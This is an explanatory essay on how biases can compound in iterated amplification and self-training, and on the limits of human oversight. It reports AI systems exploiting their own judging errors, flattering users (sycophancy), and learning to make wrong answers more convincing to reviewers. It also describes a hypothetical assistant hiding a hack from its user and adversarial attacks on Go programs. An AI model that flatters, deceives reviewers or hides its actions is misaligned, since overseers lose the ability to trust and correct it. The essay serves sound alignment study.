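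In January 2024, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta introduced self-rewarding language models, which judge their own answers in words. They first trained Llama 2 70B on a small set of human-written answers and human ratings. The model then wrote several answers to each prompt, scored each out of five, and was trained to prefer its highest-scored answer to its lowest. The newly trained model repeated the process in the next round. Human ratings were used only in the initial training, so the model was the only judge in later rounds.

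Over two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by another model, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%, so it also became a slightly better judge. But its average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552. Some of the extra length may have been useful, but the outside judge was also known to favour long answers, so the win rate can't show how much of the gain was real. Ren and colleagues saw similar growth in length when a separate model did the ranking, which suggests that the preference for length doesn't depend on a model judging itself.

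Later in 2024, Tianhao Wu and colleagues tried to correct this with a method called meta-rewarding. When several answers had nearly the same top score, they trained on a shorter one. They also had the model judge its own judgments to make it a better judge. On a version of the same test that adjusts for length, a small Llama 3 model's score rose from 22.9% to 39.4% over four rounds. The length rule, like Ren and colleagues' filters, targeted a known bias. The extra layer of judging had its own bias, because the model tended to prefer judgments that gave higher marks.

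Self-preference is harder to measure, because a model may rate its own answers highly when they are good. In 2024, Wenda Xu and colleagues compared models' scores for their own answers with a separate measure of quality. They had the models criticise and rewrite their answers several times. The rewriting made the text more fluent but widened the gap between score and quality. Accurate outside feedback reduced the gap. The models' weights didn't change, so the experiment shows self-preference growing over repeated amplification without distillation. A developer who trained the next model on these scores would pass the inflation on to it.

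Self-judging works better when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He and colleagues tested this on a number puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model proposed a solution and then judged whether it was correct. At around 200 steps the judgments became less accurate, as the model began to exploit its own mistakes as a judge. Accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions rose throughout. A version already trained to follow instructions started above 60% and passed 80%.

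The recovery is encouraging, but judging accuracy settled only somewhere above 50%, and a less trained version of the model succeeded with one wording of the judging instruction and failed with another. A judge can also check arithmetic by calculation. A model that overrates rail has no equivalent way to test its recommendation, and the same preference affects both its writing and its judging.

### Search in the game of Go

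Programs that learn Go by playing against themselves have gone through this kind of loop more times than any language model. A network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search then explores many continuations and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. The network learns to predict the search's choice and the winner of the game, and the improved network guides the next search.

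Christiano and colleagues compare their method to this one, which DeepMind's AlphaZero made famous. The search corresponds to H's team, and the network corresponds to X. The main difference is that the rules of Go provide an outside signal by determining who won each game, whereas in iterated amplification the only standard for a good answer is how H combines the subanswers. If a bias could survive many rounds even with that outside signal, there would be less reason to expect an overseer's judgment alone to correct it.

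One weakness did survive in KataGo, a free Go program that plays far better than any human. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in the program. The opponent was not a strong player in general, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by leading it into a kind of position that KataGo badly misjudged. Other leading Go programs had the same weakness, so it was not an accident of one training run. More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness.

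By then KataGo had played tens of millions of games against itself, all scored correctly under the rules. The blind spot probably persisted because these positions almost never came up. Both players were versions of the same program, so neither had learned to exploit the mistake, and it rarely decided a game. Scoring by the rules could correct only errors that affected the result of a game KataGo had played.

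KataGo's developers then added examples of the weakness to its training. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this repair in 2024, along with two of their own. The repaired program resisted the original opponent much better, but a newly trained opponent beat it in 91% of games. For their first repair, they alternated between training an opponent to beat the program and training the program to resist it. After nine rounds, a newly trained opponent still won 81% of games. Their second repair used a different type of network, which lost 78% of games. Most of the successful attacks exploited new versions of the same weakness.

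Retraining therefore shrank the part of the blind spot that the examples covered and left much of the rest. Mistakes were also easier to identify in Go than they would be for an overseer, because losing a game proves that the program made a mistake. If an attacker found a question on which H and every copy of the model forgot maintenance costs, someone would still have to recognise that the answer was wrong.

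## Does a human overseer in every round correct the drift?

Self-training and self-play run without a person, but iterated amplification has a human overseer, H, in every round. If the cost estimates have started to leave out maintenance, H can add it back. This can stop a bias from growing only if H notices the error and doesn't adopt it from the assistants.

### Assistants that want correction

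In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) argued that the assistants would help correct the drift. He calls an AI system corrigible if it helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Most agents would prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so an agent with a distorted version of H's preferences would pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share H's preferences, even if it knows those preferences only roughly, because it knows H would want the rough version improved.

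Many imperfect starting points therefore lead to the same place, which Christiano calls a "broad basin of attraction". He compares a series of such systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small stumble to one side does no lasting harm but a jump to a different part of the landscape would. Small distortions have a gain below 1, while a distortion large enough to destroy corrigibility can persist or grow. Applying this to amplification, Christiano argues that a team's values may drift as the team becomes more powerful, but that a team that is still corrigible will keep trying to correct the drift.

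For example, a corrigible assistant that favours rail might tell H that it has recommended rail in nine out of ten cities, and ask whether that reflects what H wants. Christiano thought this disposition would be fairly easy to learn, because a model doesn't need to know someone's values in detail to predict that they would object to being misled, and a more capable model should predict this better. But he described the argument as informal, and accepted that a disposition acquired by training cannot protect against failures of that training.

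The argument also depends on how much of the drift H and the assistants can detect. Suppose each round adds one point of bias, and H and the assistants together remove 30% of any existing bias they can detect each round. A detectable bias levels off at about 3.3 points, while a bias that none of them can detect reaches 10 points after ten rounds and keeps growing.

### A mistake that H and the assistants share

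Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of the scheme, argued in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) that the system formed by H and a corrigible assistant may hold a distorted version of H's true values. H might give too much weight to a current ideology, avoid arguments against it, or choose advisers who reinforce it. Corrigibility moves the assistants towards what H wants now. For the outcome to be good, something must also move H towards better values, and Dai saw no proof that anything does. If something did, other approaches to AI safety could rely on it too, and corrigibility would lose much of its claimed advantage.

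The same applies to a factual error. Assistants that defer perfectly to H would correct their own departures from H's judgment, but they would not correct H's habit of forgetting maintenance.

One commenter replied that the basin might be wide in some directions and narrow in others, and that a system that keeps checking its own reasoning could remove mistakes faster than it makes them. Another suggested that corrigibility at least avoids locking in the wrong values, since people can change their minds later. Dai answered that someone who refuses to hear counterarguments may never change their mind.

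In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai had already questioned whether corrigibility would survive amplification. A translator knows more about a language than they can explain, and can use that knowledge only when they see a whole sentence. H's sense of what would help a user may work the same way. If each copy sees only a small piece of the task, no copy can apply that sense, and the team may take requests too literally without realising it.

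In the discussion that followed, Christiano distinguished incompetence from incorrigibility. An assistant that hacks a bank to make money for its user, not knowing that the user would object, has made a mistake of competence. It is incorrigible if it hides the hack so that the user won't correct it. Christiano thought that a system could avoid the bank mistake, and that even this mistake would not push it out of the basin. Dai asked why one should call the AI unaligned but H aligned if they share a misunderstanding. Christiano replied that a giant organisation made of aligned agents can itself be unaligned. This answers the question about definitions, but it also implies that good intentions in every copy don't guarantee a good result from the team.

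In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Jeremy Gillen objected to the idea of correcting flaws one by one. A shipbuilder who can test only on a lake will soon fix every leak, but still won't know whether the ship can survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Developers can likewise fix whatever goes wrong in tests, but then they have nothing left to correct, because the remaining flaws appear only after the AI has done years of research and redesigned parts of itself. Training on examples of a fault can also make matters worse by removing the visible symptom and leaving the cause.

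Gillen accepts that better tests improve the odds, but expects the benefit to level off quickly and thinks this route is almost certain to fail. Gillen bases this view on imagining how a future system could pass every test and still go wrong, and admits that this method may overestimate the risk. The narrower point that a round of correction can remove only the faults someone detects is hard to dispute.

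### People who learned a model's bias

Experiments can at least show how people react to a biased assistant. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) trained a model on people's judgments and then had other people work with it. In the first stage, 50 people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. A neural network trained on those 5,000 answers classified 65.3% of new groups as more sad. The bias had grown from about 3 percentage points to about 15, making it about five times as large.

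The network was also slightly more accurate than the people it learned from (66% against 63%), so a developer who checked only accuracy would have called the training a success. The bias grew because the people's answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot used correct labels and switched enough of them to create a 3-point lean, the network's lean stayed at 3 points. When they used random labels with the same lean, the network answered "more sad" every time. It had no clues to the label, so its best guess was always the more common one, as with the model that recommended rail for every vague question.

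Next, 50 new people judged groups of faces, first alone and then with the network. Working alone, they began with a slight lean towards "sad" but lost it within a few blocks of trials. In the second part, they gave an answer on each trial, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. The answers they gave before seeing the network's became more biased over time, from 50.7% "more sad" in the first 50 trials to 61.4% in the last 50.

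Glickman and Sharot also ran a version in which people replaced the network. Those people learned from the original answers without exaggerating the bias, and said "more sad" 54.8% of the time. In two other versions, the researchers misled participants about whether the answers came from a person or an AI. The table compares the four versions, with 50 people in each. The middle column gives the average rise in "more sad" answers above each group's baseline.

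| Source of the answers, and what participants believed | Rise in "more sad" answers | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI, believed to be AI | 6.4 points | 32.7% |
| AI, believed to be a person | 3.9 points | 16.8% |
| People, believed to be AI | 2.5 points | 31.8% |
| People, believed to be people | 0.9 points | 11.3% |

The last rise was too small to distinguish from zero. People deferred far more often to answers they believed came from an AI, regardless of the actual source. H would know that the assistants are AI systems and would usually have good reason to think they are capable.

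In a second task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. Some worked only with an algorithm that overstated the figure by 25 points, and their own estimates rose by about 5 points. Others worked only with a perfectly accurate algorithm, and their average error fell by 3.6 points. Assistants can therefore improve or damage H's judgment, depending on their accuracy. But participants who worked with both kinds of algorithm thought the accurate one had influenced them more, although the two had influenced them equally. An overseer may therefore be unable to tell how much of a bias came from the assistants.

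The effect also appeared with a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing such pictures, people picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 38.2% of trials, up from 32.4%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no rise.

In the face task, the bias went from 3 points in the first group of people to 15 in the network and, by the end, 11 in the second group of people. Glickman and Sharot call this a snowball effect, but they went around the loop only once and didn't train a second network on the second group's answers. The participants were not experts, saw each set of faces for half a second, and couldn't check their answers. The study didn't test how long the bias lasted.

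Even so, the result matters for an overseer with independent evidence, because the earlier recurrence assumed that H's own bias stays fixed while the assistants' bias changes. Suppose H starts unbiased but adopts a share u of whatever bias the assistants have. If H gives the assistants' estimate a weight of w, the gain is w + (1 − w)u. If the weights are equal and distillation adds one point of bias per round, the bias settles at 2 points when H adopts none of the assistants' bias. It settles at 2.5 points if H adopts a fifth of their bias, as people did in the dots task, and at 8 points if H adopts three-quarters, as they had by the end of the faces task. An overseer who makes an independent estimate every round may therefore lose much of that independence just by working with the assistants.

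### Checking an answer with the model's help

H's job is closer to weighing an argument than to judging faces at a glance. Recchia and colleagues tested people on questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions with two options. They gave an initial answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. They knew the model was right most of the time, and it was right on three of each person's four questions.

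People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after talking to the model. But the model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting all its answers. On average, the conversations made people more confident in the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones, though they helped people tell the two apart. Someone who started with 50% confidence in the model's answer would typically have moved to 82% if it was right and 69% if it was wrong.

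When the model's original answer was wrong, people reached the right answer in 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of those, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people caught the model in a contradiction, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. People did correct some errors, but their main method works only on a model that contradicts itself. A more capable model with a consistent false belief would offer fewer clues.

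Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This made them less inclined to follow the model and more accurate when it was wrong, though not significantly more accurate overall. The researchers had not planned to compare the cases where the model was wrong, so that result needs repeating. It still suggests an easy precaution for amplification, in which H asks one copy to argue for rail and another for buses before hearing which option the model recommends.

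The second study gave people more time and outside information. Each of 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also received a checklist written by GPT-4. People with the checklist were right 73% of the time, people without it 74%, and GPT-4 75%. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Experts judged that at least one of the six items on each checklist could have helped people recognize a wrong answer, but often fewer than half could.

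The list of checks resembles a common situation in amplification, where H asks the assistants what might be wrong with their own answer. If the assistants have never considered maintenance, they are unlikely to suggest it.

Earlier research was more hopeful, finding that people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those data and suggest that people often answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy corrects the model only on questions that H can answer and the model gets wrong, which become rarer as models improve. Recchia and colleagues caution that their own results apply only to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. Neither study trained a new model on people's answers, so they test how well H can check one answer,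 not what happens over several rounds.

### Bringing in another model

A developer might add a different model to catch what H misses. This works best if the two models make different mistakes. A checker that catches 90% of the first model's errors lets 10% through. If it shares half of those errors and can't detect them, but still catches 90% of the rest, it lets 55% through.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike models' mistakes are. Raw agreement is misleading, because two good models will agree often just by being right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. An older measure, called error consistency, asks how much of the possible extra agreement they show:

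k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models match on 91% of questions, k is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure so that it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer.

They then had nine models judge written answers from 39 others to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this correlation arises because better models resemble the judges more and also give better answers, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored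 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the small Qwen model scored 41%.

A judge from a different company avoids the most obvious favouritism but may still share the first model's errors. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands of ability and compared each model only with those from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for accuracy. The models all date from early 2025 or before and the tests were multiple-choice, so the pattern may differ for today's models and for open-ended work. The study also found only a correlation between similarity and favouritism, which doesn't establish that similarity causes favouritism.

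Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model improved more when its mistakes differed from the weaker model's. In amplification, the teacher and student are usually closely related, so the new model is less likely to be right where the assistants are wrong.

### Learning to please the overseer

So far the assistants have not been trained to win H's approval. Developers could train them on H's preferences by asking H which of two answers is better and rewarding the model for producing answers like the one H chose. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so this can teach a model to flatter, which researchers call sycophancy.

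In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic studied what predicts people's choices in a large set of such comparisons. Agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors. Both people and the models trained to predict their preferences sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one. Training models to satisfy those preferences made some kinds of sycophancy worse, though not all.

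The same thing happened in a widely used product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively agreeable. OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in trials with a small share of users. Only some expert testers had thought something seemed slightly off.

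Users are unlikely to correct this through their ratings. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (2026) summarises a study that Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* that year. They found that flattery was common among leading models and that it made users trust and prefer a model more, but also made them less willing to take responsibility or repair a quarrel. If H reacts the same way, H will reward the flattering assistant and rely on it more in the next round.

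Suppose H slightly favours rail. H gives better marks to an assistant that reports good news about rail, so the next assistant reports more of it, and H becomes more confident in the original view. Studies provide some evidence for each part of this loop, but they don't follow the whole loop over several rounds of amplification. The closest evidence comes from Roe and colleagues' continued preference training, where traits grew, but a fixed rule chose the preferred answers rather than a person whose views could change.

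The original version of iterated amplification is less prone to this problem because its models only learn to imitate the team's answers and are not rewarded for flattering H.

### The errors that survive review

Flattery is one case of a broader problem. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Their argument is about AI systems that do safety research and is not an experimental finding, but the same reasoning applies to any overseer who rewards answers.

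For example, suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which H would notice 90. Training removes nine-tenths of the errors H would notice and none of the others, leaving 9 that H would notice and 10 that H would not. The model now makes 19 errors instead of 100, but H would notice only 47% of them, down from 90%. H's experience with earlier models would therefore lead H to underestimate how many errors remain.

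The number of hidden errors can also rise if training rewards persuasive mistakes. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on human approval, or on a model's prediction of it, and then had people check the answers within a few minutes. The training made the models more convincing but not more often correct. People approved wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 points on programming problems. This supports the argument when reviewers have little time, but it doesn't show how well a careful team with hours to check would do.

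Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes unlike any a person would make, which reviewers don't know to look for. The systems may also rely on arguments that people can't follow, or produce so much work that reviewers have to rush. An error can spread further if the system also designs the measures of success. If an assistant invents a flawed test of whether a transit plan is good, every plan that a developer later optimises against that test will inherit the flaw.

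Scientists have corrected many errors of judgment because later experiments exposed them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the ether, but the field abandoned this idea after experiments and a new theory contradicted it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety can't rely on this kind of correction, because the failure that exposes a bad safety assessment could be catastrophic.

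### Allowing for an overseer who is sometimes wrong

If H can't find every error, a method could be designed to tolerate some. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the Bowkis paper, outlined one way to do this for AISI in 2025. His approach is for debate, a related method in which two AI systems argue and a person answers the questions that decide the argument. Like amplification, debate builds a large conclusion out of many small human judgments, so a systematic error in those judgments can undermine both methods.

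Irving assumes that the person is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, and that no one knows which ones. The errors may be systematic. For example, the person could be wrong on every question about maintenance, as long as those questions make up no more than ε of the distribution.

One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may choose a set of questions, up to a fraction ε of μ, and replace the person's answers to them with any others. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that holds up wherever the errors might be. Suppose she argues that rail will stay within budget, and her whole case depends on one answer about maintenance. Bob replaces that answer and wins. Alice wins if she can reach the same conclusion by several routes and Bob can't block them all within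 his limit.

The limit means little unless we specify μ, which could describe the questions people normally face or the questions skilled debaters ask. Someone who is right about 99% of ordinary questions could be wrong about most of the strange ones that a debater picks to exploit their weaknesses. Irving noted that we can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but we still have to assume that people answer them well enough. He also left open what happens when debaters have limited ability, as real ones do.

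Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Measuring how often people are wrong requires correct answers, and nobody has those for the questions that matter most here. Dai also doubted that useful arguments would survive the procedure. If μ covers a million questions and ε is 1%, Bob can replace 10,000 answers. Those might include every answer relevant to a single transit line, in which case Alice could never prove anything about the line from the person's answers.

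In reply to the point about measurement, Irving said that more effort can sometimes produce better answers. A developer could give a sample of questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, and count how often the usual overseer disagrees with them. This gives some idea of ε if the developer knows μ, which Irving acknowledged is hard. The comparison would also miss any error that the larger teams share with the overseer. If transit experts everywhere underestimate maintenance, they will agree with H, and the measured error rate will be too low.

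Irving also suggested raising ε until the system stopped making progress on its intended work, then lowering it slightly. He called this option not amazing, but expected that developers would have to set many safety limits this way. It gives as much protection as the work allows, which may be less than the overseer's actual error rate requires.
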